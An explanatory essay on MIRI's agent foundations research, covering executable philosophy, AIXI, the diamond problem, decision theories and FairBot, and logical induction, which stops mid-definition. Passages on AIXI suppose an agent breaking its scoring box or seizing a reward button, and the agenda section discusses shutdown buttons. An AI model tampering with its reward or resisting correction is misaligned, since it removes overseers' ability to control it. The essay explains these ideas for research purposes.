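# Executable philosophy and MIRI's agent foundations research

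## What executable philosophy asks for, and how MIRI made a research agenda of it

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a research organisation in Berkeley, California, that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its mission is to ensure that the creation of machines smarter than humans has a positive impact. MIRI's researchers call such a machine "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. From 2013 they approached the problem of aligning AI mainly through mathematics. This work became known as agent foundations, the study of how an ideal agent should reason, decide and model the world. An agent is any system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal.

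That study includes some old philosophical questions. A designer has to say what makes a choice good if the machine is to choose well, and which conclusions the evidence supports if it is to learn. Philosophers have long debated both questions, usually in terms that a programmer cannot use directly. Yudkowsky calls philosophy that a programmer could use "executable philosophy".

### The two demands and the working rules

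In *Executable philosophy*, an entry in a wiki on AI alignment, Yudkowsky (2016) makes two demands of philosophical analysis. First, its terms must be useful in writing programs. He calls such an analysis "effective" in the sense of Alan Turing, the mathematician who made precise the idea of a procedure that a machine can carry out step by step. Second, it must produce adequate answers within years or decades, because people building AI cannot wait for centuries. The word "executable" covers both demands, since people execute both programs and business plans.

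Because the work needs to move quickly, Yudkowsky treats reductionism as settled, by which he means that the universe is fundamentally one mathematically simple physical process with nothing non-natural added. He thinks the support for this from physics is stronger than any philosophical argument against it, so he asks which reduction of a thing is correct rather than whether it has one. He also cautions that most naturalistic theories of any given thing are wrong, and that mentioning quarks does not by itself make a theory more credible.

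Executable philosophy also has a rule for confusing questions, which is to ask what in the brain produces the confusion. Instead of asking whether free will is compatible with determinism, for example, Yudkowsky asks which algorithm in the human brain produces the feeling that the two conflict. This question must have an answer even if "free will" turns out to mean nothing coherent, because people certainly have the feeling and something in their brains causes it. He rejects the reply that a sense of free will helped our ancestors in social life, because it explains why the feeling evolved but not how the brain produces it. The inquiry is over when the confusion is gone, and one check is whether we could write the code for an AI that would be confused in the same way.

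Yudkowsky also recasts philosophical questions as parts of a question about designing an AI. "What is goodness made out of?" becomes "How do we design an AI that computes goodness?" He uses chess as an example. Suppose someone writes twenty pages analysing the goodness of a chess move in terms of which moves are better than others. This brings nobody closer to a chess program, because "better" is as far from code as "good" was. *Unbounded analysis*, a companion entry in the same wiki, describes an imaginary programmer who trusts such an analysis. The programmer writes the code that displays the board and reads in moves, using random numbers for the goodness of each move in the meantime, and discovers only at the last module that the analysis gives no way to compute it. Yudkowsky also warns against the opposite mistake, which he calls greedy reductionism. This is finding one thing that a program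 can compute, such as control of the centre, and treating it as the whole of goodness in chess.

Yudkowsky also argues that academic philosophers have little incentive to settle a dispute, because they can keep publishing on an open one. In metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what could make them true, he sees a proliferation of theories about non-natural properties, while the few naturalists are still defending naturalism instead of building on it. He adds that many philosophers have never learned to notice which of their concepts a programmer could turn into working code.

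A philosopher could reply that naturalism has been a major position in English-speaking philosophy at least since W. V. Quine, and that arguments about particular reductions continue largely because no one has found a reduction that the others accept. Calling a premise settled saves time but isn't evidence for it. Some of philosophers' formal work has also been used in computing. Arthur Prior developed a logic of tense in the 1950s for philosophical reasons, and engineers now use its descendants to verify hardware and software.

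Read modestly, the demand is a test of usefulness. A designer has to put something into the machine, so a theory that gives no hint of what to put there doesn't help, even if it is true. The chess example supports this reading. But Yudkowsky also holds that most philosophical issues worth pursuing should be rephrased as questions about AI design, even for philosophy's own purposes, and the chess example does little to support that. Telling someone to start with the algorithm won't persuade them if they doubt that goodness is the kind of thing an algorithm could compute.

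### Earlier versions, from 2008

Yudkowsky had published much of the method by March 2008, in a series of blog posts on reductionism that he names as an earlier guide to some of the same ideas. *Righting a Wrong Question*, of 9 March, replaces "Why do I have free will?" with "Why do I think I have free will?" Yudkowsky applies this approach to an easy case, his belief that he is wearing socks. He traces the belief back through his visual cortex and retina to light reflected from the socks, so the socks explain the belief. A belief in a desert lake that is really a mirage can be traced the same way, but there is no lake in the chain.

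In *Dissolving the Question*, from the same month, he asks the reader, as homework, to write a "stack trace" of the mental algorithms behind the free-will debate. A stack trace is a programmer's listing of which routine called which, up to the point of interest. The premise about physics is in *Reductionism* (16 March 2008), where he argues that our models of the world have many levels but the world itself has only the level of fundamental physics. The two posts on questions are about human psychology, and in them he doesn't set a deadline or ask the reader to design a machine.

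### From philosophy to a test about computing power

MIRI's plans a few years later included both of those elements. In MIRI's *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director, illustrated the path in the title with the study of causes. For centuries philosophers wondered how we can learn what causes what, and their work made ideas such as counterfactual, probability and correlation more precise. In the 1990s the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others showed mathematically that one can sometimes infer causes from data without an experiment. Engineers then wrote software that does this in seconds. Muehlhauser placed each sub-problem of "Friendly AI", MIRI's earlier term for an aligned AI, somewhere on the same path. He borrowed the phrase "philosophy with a deadline" from the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

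Pearl's mathematics is a good example, but it also supports the philosophers' approach, because it came after centuries of the sort of clarification that Yudkowsky thinks too slow. Muehlhauser acknowledged that people are fairly good at turning mathematics into engineering but much less good at turning philosophy into mathematics without losing something. He pointed to Solomonoff induction, a formal theory of learning from evidence that some very able people had wrongly declared a complete solution to the problem of induction.

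Nate Soares, who succeeded Muehlhauser in June 2015, turned the outlook into a way of finding problems. In *MIRI's Approach* (2015), he asks what we would still be unable to solve even if the challenge were far simpler, for example if we had unlimited computing power. We know how to solve some AI problems in principle but have yet to solve them in practice. MIRI chose to work on problems that we could not solve by brute force on a computer of any size.

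Soares explains the difference with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued correctly that a supposed chess-playing automaton, the Mechanical Turk, must conceal a person. But he also argued that no machine could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before and no chess move does. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly. It lists every legal move, every reply, and so on to the end of every possible game, marks each ending as a win, draw or loss, and works backwards. The search is finite because a game is drawn after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. How good a move is can then be defined in code as the best result the player can force after making it.

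No computer can search that whole tree. According to *Unbounded analysis*, it took another 47 years and several new ideas before the computer Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Still, someone with only Poe's understanding could not have started on the practical program.

### AIXI and the diamond machine

AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, is the nearest thing to Shannon's program for a general agent. On each turn, the agent sends out an action, and the environment then sends back an observation and a numerical reward.

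1. Take every possible computer program as a hypothesis about the environment.
2. Discard each program whose output disagrees with what the agent has observed so far.
3. Give each remaining program of *n* bits the weight 2⁻ⁿ, so that a hypothesis 10 bits long counts eight times as much as one of 13 bits.
4. Use the weighted programs to predict the rewards that would follow from each course of action, and take the first step of the course with the highest expected total.

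AIXI is uncomputable because it considers infinitely many programs, and no general method can tell which of them will ever produce an output. Capping the length and running time of the hypotheses makes it an ordinary program that would run on a large enough computer. Soares means this capped version when he writes that we could solve computer vision by brute force, given an indestructible box that presents pictures and questions about them and scores the answers. The box has to be indestructible because the algorithm uses only the score a hypothesis predicts and never examines the hypothesis itself. If the agent could break the box, the highest-scoring plan would very likely be to open it and fix the score at the maximum.

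Soares also imagines a case without a score, in which a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to the internet and to robotic factories, has the goal of making the universe contain as much diamond as possible. Diamond here means carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms. The program has to build a model of the world, predict what would follow from each plan, and work out how much diamond each predicted future contains.

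AIXI's hypotheses are useless for that last step, because each is an arbitrary program that reproduces the observations, and nothing in it marks which part stands for a carbon atom. Labelling the atoms in the machine's first model would not be enough. The label "carbon" would have to survive each change of model, as when the machine discovers that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons, and later discovers quantum mechanics. No one could say how to make it survive, even with unlimited computing power. If a human supervisor instead pressed a reward button whenever diamond appeared, the machine would again be pursuing the score, and would have an incentive to take control of the button.

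In a question session on the Effective Altruism Forum in June 2015, Soares said that he would not know how to write the diamond program for any computer. He hoped for a "fully naturalized AIXI" in the next five years, meaning an account of how to build an aligned AI by brute force without AIXI's assumption that the agent stands outside its world.

Soares argues from history that such an account would help people build real systems. Turing and Alonzo Church worked out the theory of computation before there were computers, and Andrey Kolmogorov's foundations for probability help engineers who will never build a perfect reasoner. However, he cites only successes and leaves out the foundational programmes that led nowhere. He also grants that researchers were making good progress with neural networks without a theory of why they work. His case therefore also depends on the premise that trial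 and error is too risky with a machine smarter than its makers.

He supports this with a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillating circuit. The search found a design that used the circuit board's tracks as a radio and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. A simulation with only the features that seemed relevant would have missed this. The experiment is good evidence that search finds solutions nobody expected, but weaker evidence for MIRI's remedy, since a theory of ideal agents is unlikely to have predicted the radio.

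*Unbounded analysis* acknowledges the method's hazards. Nobody can run the code, so mistakes that a computer would have exposed go unnoticed. An author can also hide the difficulty in a symbol, for instance by adding a term to AIXI for "the value of everything that damages the agent's own hardware" without saying how to compute it.

### The agenda of 2014

MIRI announced its research agenda on 23 December 2014, in *Our new technical research agenda overview*. The agenda was then titled "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests". MIRI added the name "agent foundations" in 2016 to distinguish it from a second agenda, on machine learning. The revised edition is Soares and Fallenstein (2014), *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. The revision softened at least one claim. In the 2014 text, it is "necessary" to understand in theory why one may trust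 a system, while in the later text a formal understanding is "important".

The agenda has three parts. Highly reliable agent design means building an agent that dependably pursues whatever goal it has. Error-tolerant design means building agents that let their programmers correct them. A small test case is a machine that shuts down when someone presses a button but has no incentive to cause or prevent the press. Value specification means giving the agent good goals, probably by having it learn them. That is harder than it sounds, because an agent that learns from examples of happy people might conclude that humans value human-shaped dolls with happy faces. Soares and Fallenstein gave most space to the four problems of highly reliable agent design, where they found the most questions they could work on right away.

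Research on realistic world-models addresses a failure of AIXI. A real agent is a physical part of the world, so its hypotheses should include only worlds that contain it. Nobody had said which worlds those are or how to weigh them. This research also covers the diamond problem under the name ontology identification, which is the problem of finding what a goal refers to within a model of the world.

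Decision theory is about which of the available actions is best. A deterministic program will take exactly one action, but to compare its options it needs to work out what would happen if it took one of the others. Soares and Fallenstein use the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both do better if both cooperate. If two copies of one program play without contact, standard causal reasoning holds the other copy's choice fixed and recommends defection, even though the copies must make the same choice. A logical counterfactual is a statement about what would follow if a fixed computation had a different output, and there was no satisfactory theory of such statements. It is also unclear what should count as a copy, since the other player might run the same algorithm in another programming language, or match the first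 only 98% of the time. Soares and Fallenstein saw Wei Dai's updateless decision theory as a promising lead.

Logical uncertainty is easiest to see with a box that has one chute going in and two coming out. A complicated contraption inside sends a ball to one of the two exits. Ordinary probability theory covers a reasoner who does not know which contraption is in the box, but it assumes that anyone who does know can tell at once where the ball will come out. A real reasoner may know every part and still lack the time to work out the ball's path, and then needs a sensible probability for each exit.

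Vingean reflection, named after the writer Vernor Vinge, concerns an agent that builds a successor smarter than itself. The agent cannot check in advance everything the successor will do, or the successor would not be smarter. It would like to argue that the successor reasons as it does, and that its own reasoning is sound. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is an obstacle, because a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. *Unbounded analysis* rules out using unlimited computing power to simulate the successor exactly, because the agent would then have to be larger than its successor, and the original problem would no longer arise.

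Soares and Fallenstein chose problems on four grounds: researchers could make progress on them now, few others were working on them, they mattered for aligned systems in particular, and it would be unsafe to leave them to an AI. They omitted program verification, which they considered crucial, because many people were already studying it. The third ground is the weakest. They admit that decision theory and logical uncertainty may look like general AI theory, and that progress there could help anyone build a more capable machine. They answer that flawed methods might be enough to make a machine capable but probably not to make it aligned. In the question session, Soares accepted the drawback, saying he would rather have ten years with sound foundations than twenty in which people spent nineteen on hacks and one on patches.

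Some researchers questioned whether safety had to come from the foundations up. In an October 2013 conversation that MIRI (2014) published, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt argued that enough technical work on safety might allow engineers to add it later in a system's development. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, doubted that an AI would be dangerous just because it contained opaque, learned modules.

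### How much the agenda owes to the ideal

Yudkowsky's entry on executable philosophy was last edited on 7 June 2016, almost eighteen months after the agenda came out, so its present text cannot have been the agenda's source. Soares and Fallenstein do not use the phrase "executable philosophy". They label only one of their open problems "philosophical", the question of how to act when uncertain about what one ought to do, and call the others "technical".

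The link between executable philosophy and MIRI's agenda is an inference, though a fairly strong one. Yudkowsky co-founded the institute, and MIRI's page for the agenda lists him as a co-author of one of the six supporting papers. Both use much the same method, which is to replace a vague notion with something one could program and to treat failure to do so as a sign of confusion. Poe's argument about chess appears in Yudkowsky's entry, in *Unbounded analysis*, in Soares's post and in the agenda. But in the 2013 conversation, Muehlhauser gave quite different reasons for MIRI's turn to technical work. He thought that nobody else would do it, that it would attract stronger thinkers, and that academics took more notice of it than of work on strategy. The ideal probably shaped which problems MIRI chose and how it stated them more than it shaped the decision to do mathematics at all.

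It also provides a standard for judging results, with three categories. A result may run on a real computer, as Pearl's methods for inferring causes do. It may be a program that would run given unlimited computing power, like Shannon's perfect chess player or, if we allow infinitely many steps, AIXI. Or it may be something no one can yet state as a program, as was true of the diamond machine in 2015.

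## Decision theory written as an algorithm

Philosophers argued about how to choose between actions long before MIRI existed, and they had already written their rival theories as formulas. In each theory, an agent scores an action by supposing that she takes it, multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability on that supposition, and adding up the results. She then takes the action with the highest score. The theories differ over what it means to suppose that she takes an action.

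Evidential decision theory treats the action as evidence about the outcome and uses the ordinary conditional probability P(outcome | action), so anything correlated with the action can affect the result. In causal decision theory, the action is an intervention. The agent imagines changing her action and everything it causes, while holding the rest of the world fixed. In Judea Pearl's notation, the probability she uses is P(outcome | do(action)).

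### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known case that divides the two theories, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A transparent box A holds $1,000, and an opaque box B holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take box B alone or both boxes. A predictor has already filled box B if she expected the agent to take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) use in *Functional Decision Theory*, the predictor has been right 99% of the time. An evidential agent calculates as follows:

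- Box B alone: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

She takes only box B, because one-boxing has the higher expected payoff whenever the predictor is more than 50.05% accurate.

A causal agent reasons that nothing she does now can change what is in box B. If she assigns probability *p* to the box being full, taking it alone is worth *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever *p* is. She therefore takes both. The predictor has usually foreseen this and left box B empty, so she usually leaves with $1,000. Causal theorists know this, but reply that the predictor has chosen to reward irrational people, and that the reward doesn't make their behaviour rational.

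Evidential theory has trouble with a different case. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) imagines a gene that causes fatal throat abscesses and also makes people like chewing gum. Gum itself protects the throat. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers and 99% of non-chewers die. Among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. Chewing lowers the risk of death for both groups, but deciding to chew is evidence of having the gene, so a simple evidential agent gives up gum. Some evidential theorists answer that the agent would already have noticed her craving, so her decision would give her no further evidence. They generally accept that the same defence leads her to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

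Nozick had asked what difference between two such cases could justify taking one box but chewing the gum. Yudkowsky answers that a causal agent would commit to taking one box before the predictor examines her, because her commitment would cause the predictor to fill that box. She has no reason to commit to avoiding gum, because doing so can't change her genes.

### From the act to the program

Someone writing an AI is in the position of an agent who can still commit to a choice in advance. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2009) asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, with access to its own source code S and an input X that contains all its memories and sense data, and to consider what it should output. "Run S" doesn't answer this, because the question is what S should be. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem will examine the code later,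 even a programmer who accepts causal decision theory should write a program that takes one box, and can do so without deciding whether the act of one-boxing is rational.

The step from there to a new theory of rational choice is more controversial. One could defend standard theory by saying that a decision rule is not at fault if it leads to disaster only for agents who cannot bind themselves. *Binding and Its Consequences*, by the philosopher Christopher Meacham (2009), examines this defence and suggests rejecting it. Dai and Yudkowsky went further and looked for a rule that would make binding unnecessary.

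Under Yudkowsky's **timeless decision theory**, an agent chooses as though she controlled the output of the abstract computation she is carrying out, wherever it runs. Two working calculators will both show 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, though neither affects the other. Yudkowsky takes Pearl's causal diagrams and adds a node for the output of the agent's computation. In Newcomb's problem, arrows lead from this node to both her action and the prediction. Both change when she imagines a different output, so she takes one box. In the chewing gum problem, no arrow leads from the node to the gene, so she chews the gum.

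In Dai's **updateless decision theory**, the universe is itself a program that calls S somewhere. The agent asks how the whole program would run if S gave one output or another on input X. It doesn't begin by discarding the possibilities that its observations rule out. In the later form that McAllister (2011) sets out in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, the agent makes a single choice of a complete policy, which is a table that assigns an output to every input. It scores each policy *f* by

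EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, E) × U(E),

where E is a possible history of the world, U(E) is its value, and M(*f*, E) is its probability if the agent adopts *f*. The agent then looks up its input in the best table. Choosing the whole table matters when copies have to coordinate. Suppose two copies, numbered 1 and 2, win a prize only if they press different buttons. A table can specify A for copy 1 and B for copy 2, but an agent that works out each answer separately may have no reason to make them differ.

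Timeless and updateless theory give different answers to a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Vladimir Nesov (2009) imagines that Omega, an honest and reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. On tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. On heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. The coin has landed tails. A timeless agent updates on this result, sees only a loss of $100, and refuses. An updateless agent compares policies as if the coin had not yet been tossed. Paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 on average and refusing is worth nothing, so it pays. If the timeless agent had known about the game in advance, it would have wanted to bind itself to pay, which is the same fault that Yudkowsky found in causal theory.

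**Functional decision theory** is the name that Yudkowsky and Soares gave to the whole approach in 2017. They write it as

FDT(P, G, x) = the action *a* that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = *a*)).

P is the agent's probabilities, x is what she has observed, V is the value of the outcome, and G is a graph of what depends on what, including on the output of a computation. A causal agent intervenes on her physical action, whereas a functional agent intervenes on the output of her decision procedure. The functional agent uses her observation to determine which output to vary, but not to remove possibilities from the calculation, so she too would pay Omega. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that selects policies, which is close to Dai's theory. Levinstein and Soares published a related paper, *Cheating Death in Damascus*, in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 2020.

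### Two programs that read each other's code

All three theories need a way to work out what would follow from an output. In one special setting, mathematical proof is enough. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), which grew out of an April 2013 MIRI workshop, studies programs that play the game once after reading each other's source code. Earlier researchers had found a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. It is safe, but an extra comment in the opponent's code is enough to make it defect. Simulating the opponent doesn't work either, since two such programs would simulate each other forever.

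FairBot instead looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if one exists and otherwise defects. The proofs are in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. If those axioms prove only truths, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

The outcome is less obvious when FairBot meets another FairBot. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so mutual defection seems as consistent as mutual cooperation. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, determines which occurs. The notation □φ means "there is a proof of φ in Peano arithmetic". The theorem is that if Peano arithmetic proves □φ → φ, then it proves φ. In other words, Peano arithmetic can prove "if φ has a proof, then φ is true" only when it can also prove φ itself. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case in which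 φ is a contradiction.

Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. From the programs' code, Peano arithmetic proves □A → B and □B → A.
2. So it proves that if A and B both have proofs, then both are true.
3. A proof of "A and B" contains a proof of each, so it also proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, it therefore proves "A and B".
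5. Each FairBot's condition is met, and both cooperate.

Vladimir Slepnev had found this result earlier, in an unpublished draft. The two programs can be written in different languages and can search for proofs in somewhat different formal systems.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, even though it would gain more by defecting. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot avoids this by also requiring a proof that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It searches for this proof in Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. The extra axiom is necessary because FairBot defects against a constant defector only if Peano arithmetic contains no false proof that the defector cooperates. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against the unconditional cooperator. It still isn't the best program against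 every opponent, because one can always write an opponent that punishes it for some feature of its behaviour.

The FairBot of the theorem is a formula of arithmetic with no limit on the length of proofs. A practical version would search all proofs up to some length N, and Barasz and colleagues explain that it cooperates with itself if N is large enough. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Andrew Critch, 2016) works out a theorem for such limited agents in detail. Two of the 2014 paper's six authors wrote a program that confirmed the paper's results, but it relies on a shortcut for players whose behaviour can be described by a formula in the logic of provability. Given two such formulas, it computes what the players will do. Barasz and colleagues warn that the full computations might be intractably long, and say that they have shown this kind of cooperation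 to be possible rather than practical. Researchers still use the idea. For example, *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) goes through the FairBot proof in an appendix.

### The missing account of logical counterfactuals

If a functional agent's procedure outputs "one box" on some input, that output is mathematically necessary. To consider the alternative, the agent has to suppose something as impossible as 6,288 + 1,048 equaling another number. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they cannot define this kind of supposition. Their formula instead takes the graph G as given, and they call finding such a graph from evidence perhaps the theory's largest open problem.

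Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed the paper for a journal that rejected it, explained in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) why this worried him. In ordinary mathematics, everything follows from a falsehood. If it is mathematically false that the procedure gives another output, then supposing that it does implies that box B is empty, that it is full, and that it contains a round square. The agent also can't keep all her other mathematical beliefs, because some of them entail that the supposition is false. Schwarz wondered why she shouldn't instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes both boxes, which is false but not impossible.

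Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. They note that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. This comparison is only partly helpful because nobody knows whether the conjecture is true, while an agent who has worked out what she will do must suppose the opposite of something she knows.

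Abram Demski, a researcher in the same tradition, gave a stronger reply in comments on a later critique. He argued that causal decision theory also needs someone to supply a graph and, in a deterministic world, requires the agent to imagine doing something she can't do. He concedes that the difficulty would seem damning if any other approach could avoid it, but he doubts that any can. The parallel is only partial, because Pearl showed how to infer many causal graphs from data and nobody has done the same for logical graphs. Demski also points to a toy version of updateless theory that derives the consequences of each action from what the agent can prove. Such agents face the five-and-ten problem, in which a proof about their own choice can lead them to take $5 over $10.

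### Which algorithm is the predictor running?

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill questions whether there is any fact for such a graph to represent. He describes a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The two calculators run different algorithms if the sign means the same in both places, but the same algorithm in different notation if its meaning is reversed abroad. MacAskill thinks the physical machines alone don't determine which is the case. If he is right, nothing determines whether Newcomb's predictor is running the agent's algorithm, or what the agent should do.

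Demski replies that he needs facts about computations anyway, because he thinks that whether an organism is suffering depends on which computation is going on in it. This reply won't persuade anyone who rejects that view of the mind. The objection has less force when programs exchange source code in languages whose meaning both sides know, as FairBot and its opponents do. It is most serious for human predictors and other physical systems that nobody designed to run a particular algorithm.

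MacAskill makes a related but simpler point that a predictor may not model the agent at all. For example, Scots might tend to take one box and the English both, and the predictor might look only at nationality. An agent following functional decision theory would then seem to treat the correlation as merely statistical and take both boxes. Demski is willing to accept two-boxing in some cases like this. MacAskill answers that the original intuition for one-boxing didn't depend on how the predictor made the prediction, so the theory loses much of its appeal if it recommends two-boxing here. He has a point, though a programmer might still want to distinguish a predictor that reads the agent's code from one that looks only at the agent's label.

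### Bombs and blackmailers

In MacAskill's best-known case, Bomb, an agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it, and Right is empty but costs $100. A long-dead predictor put the bomb in Left because the predictor expected the agent to take Right, and wrote a note explaining this. The predictor's error rate is one in a trillion trillion. The agent is alone in the universe and will never face another predictor. Under functional decision theory, she should take Left. MacAskill objects that she can see exactly what each choice will bring, so on any acceptable theory she should choose the better outcome.

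Demski defends taking Left as a good policy that has had extraordinarily bad luck. If death is as bad as losing D dollars, a policy of taking Left has an expected loss of D/10²⁴ dollars, while a policy of taking Right has an expected loss of about $100. Left is better unless D is more than 10²⁶. On this view, the agent who sees the bomb is like a gambler who has lost a bet at excellent odds. Unlike a gambler who has already lost, though, the agent can still avoid the bomb by taking Right.

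Dai concedes more in his reply. If the predictor's simulation of the agent saw no bomb, what the agent does on seeing one made no difference to the prediction, and she should take Right under updateless theory too. If the simulation did see a bomb, she can't tell whether she is the simulation or the real person. If she cares only about herself, she should take Right, since the choice can hurt her only if she is real. Updateless theory can't represent this self-interest, because it assigns values to whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me". Dai considers this a problem for applying the theory to humans, but not necessarily to AIs, which we needn't build to be selfish.

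Schwarz had made a similar complaint with a milder example. Someone can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 once, but under functional decision theory, she should refuse because people who refuse are seldom blackmailed. He calls this insane, though he admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. Refusing is correct under the theory only if the blackmailer is very reliable. If ruin costs $1,000,000, the agent should refuse only if the blackmailer would mistakenly target a refuser less than one time in a million.

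In another of Schwarz's cases, a man wonders whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He believes that his father followed functional theory and faced the same choice. If following the theory meant not having children, he would probably not exist, so under the theory he should have them. Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that their theory does best in "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends solely on the agent's own behaviour in the dilemma. They might call this problem unfair because the father's choice matters. But the twin's choice matters in much the same way in a prisoner's dilemma between identical twins, which they count as a success for the theory. They admit that they have no formal definition of fairness.

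### A theory of acts or a guide for programmers

Much of the dispute comes from confusing two things that MacAskill distinguishes, a standard for judging acts and a procedure for making decisions. He accepts that it can be best to be the sort of person who cooperates, for example when others can tell this in advance, but he holds that each act of cooperation is irrational. Schwarz would design an agent that follows causal decision theory but has different values, such as enough pride to refuse blackmailers whatever the consequences. Both therefore accept that a designer may want a machine that refuses to pay.

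The designer's question is the one that matters for executable philosophy, and the critics' examples are weaker objections there than they seem. However, MacAskill argues that the best procedure for a real machine depends on its environment and computing resources, and will be much messier than any of these theories. Yudkowsky, Soares and Demski have no answer to this beyond the hope that an approximation to a good ideal will share its strengths.

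The argument continued in 2026. In June, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, objected that believers in the theory would do badly if a government tortured them for believing it. A reader replied that one can imagine a government punishing belief in any theory. A July post, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026), proposes keeping the recommendations but explaining them as cooperation with one's past self. This fits the designer's question well, because the programmer is in effect the past self.

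Dai has become less confident. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), he writes that he is not sure whether updateless theory is even on the right track. He thinks MIRI should have presented this line of work as a set of new puzzles rather than as a clear advance. In one of his puzzles, a population of mostly timeless or updateless agents and a few causal ones is randomly paired to play the prisoner's dilemma once. If nobody can tell who is who, the causal agents do better, because they defect against opponents who mostly cooperate. Another puzzle is that humans, unlike the AI in his 2009 post, cannot read their own source code. As far as he knew, nobody had a definitive solution to any of them.

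### How far each theory is a program

How the theories fare on the three-way test depends on whether a person first describes the problem for the machine.

| | With a hand-made description of the problem | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential and causal theory | Run on a real computer | Run in part, where software can learn the probabilities or causes from data |
| Timeless theory | Runs on a real computer | No one can state it as a program |
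| Updateless theory | Runs on a real computer for small one-player games, and given unlimited computing power for any finite one | No one can state it as a program |
| Functional theory | Runs on a real computer | No one can state it as a program |
| FairBot | Runs on a real computer, using formulas for both players | Would run on the players' source code, given enough computing power |

The three "no one" entries have much the same cause. Dai's 2009 algorithm calls a "mathematical intuition subroutine" to determine what would follow from each output, but he did not specify how that subroutine works. Whoever draws the graphs for timeless and functional decision theory has to make the same judgement. FairBot doesn't need it because it only checks whether a certain proof exists, without considering what would happen if it acted differently. But people devised FairBot for one game, and the theories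 were supposed to let a machine find such rules itself.

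## Logical induction and embedded agency

Dai's updateless agent needs a subroutine that can estimate what a computation would output before anyone has run it. In September 2016, five MIRI researchers published a program that makes such estimates and proved that the estimates become good in the long run. The program is far too slow to use and doesn't choose actions, but it answers many of the 2014 agenda's questions about logical uncertainty.

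### Why ordinary probability theory falls short

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer that works out whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is odd or even. Someone who knows the program can find out the answer just by thinking for longer. In seminar slides on the paper, Garrabrant and colleagues give a similar example, in which the probability that the tenth digit of √10 is a 7 might reasonably be 10% after a minute, 1% after a day and 0% in the limit.

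Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow the 10% or the 1%. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows from the definition of π alone, so every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. The digit being a 7 must then be as probable as 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit isn't a 7, the probability that it is must be zero.

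The usual argument for these laws is that anyone who breaks them is open to a "Dutch book", a set of bets that each look fair but together lose money whatever happens. That standard is too strict for a limited reasoner, because a bookmaker can beat her by knowing a theorem that she doesn't. The statistician I. J. Good had recognised the problem by 1950, and philosophers later called for a weaker condition. Garrabrant and colleagues require that no bookmaker with an efficient strategy can win without limit.

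### Probabilities as prices

They picture a reasoner's beliefs as a market that opens once a day. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, so a price of 75 cents means a probability of 75%. The definition uses three other ideas:

- **A deductive process** slowly publishes theorems. By day *n*, for example, it might have published every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most *n* characters.
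- **A trader** is a program that issues a rule each day for buying and selling shares at the day's prices. It is efficiently computable if the time it takes to produce the rule for day *n* is at most some polynomial in *n*, such as *n*³.
- **A plausible world** on day *n* is an assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence that makes the theorems published so far true and treats words like "and" and "not" correctly. It may still contain contradictions that nobody has found.

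If T₁, T₂ and so on are a trader's daily trades, and W(T) is what a trade is worth in world W after subtracting its cost, the trader's possible net worths are

{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : *n* is any day and W is any world plausible on day *n* }.

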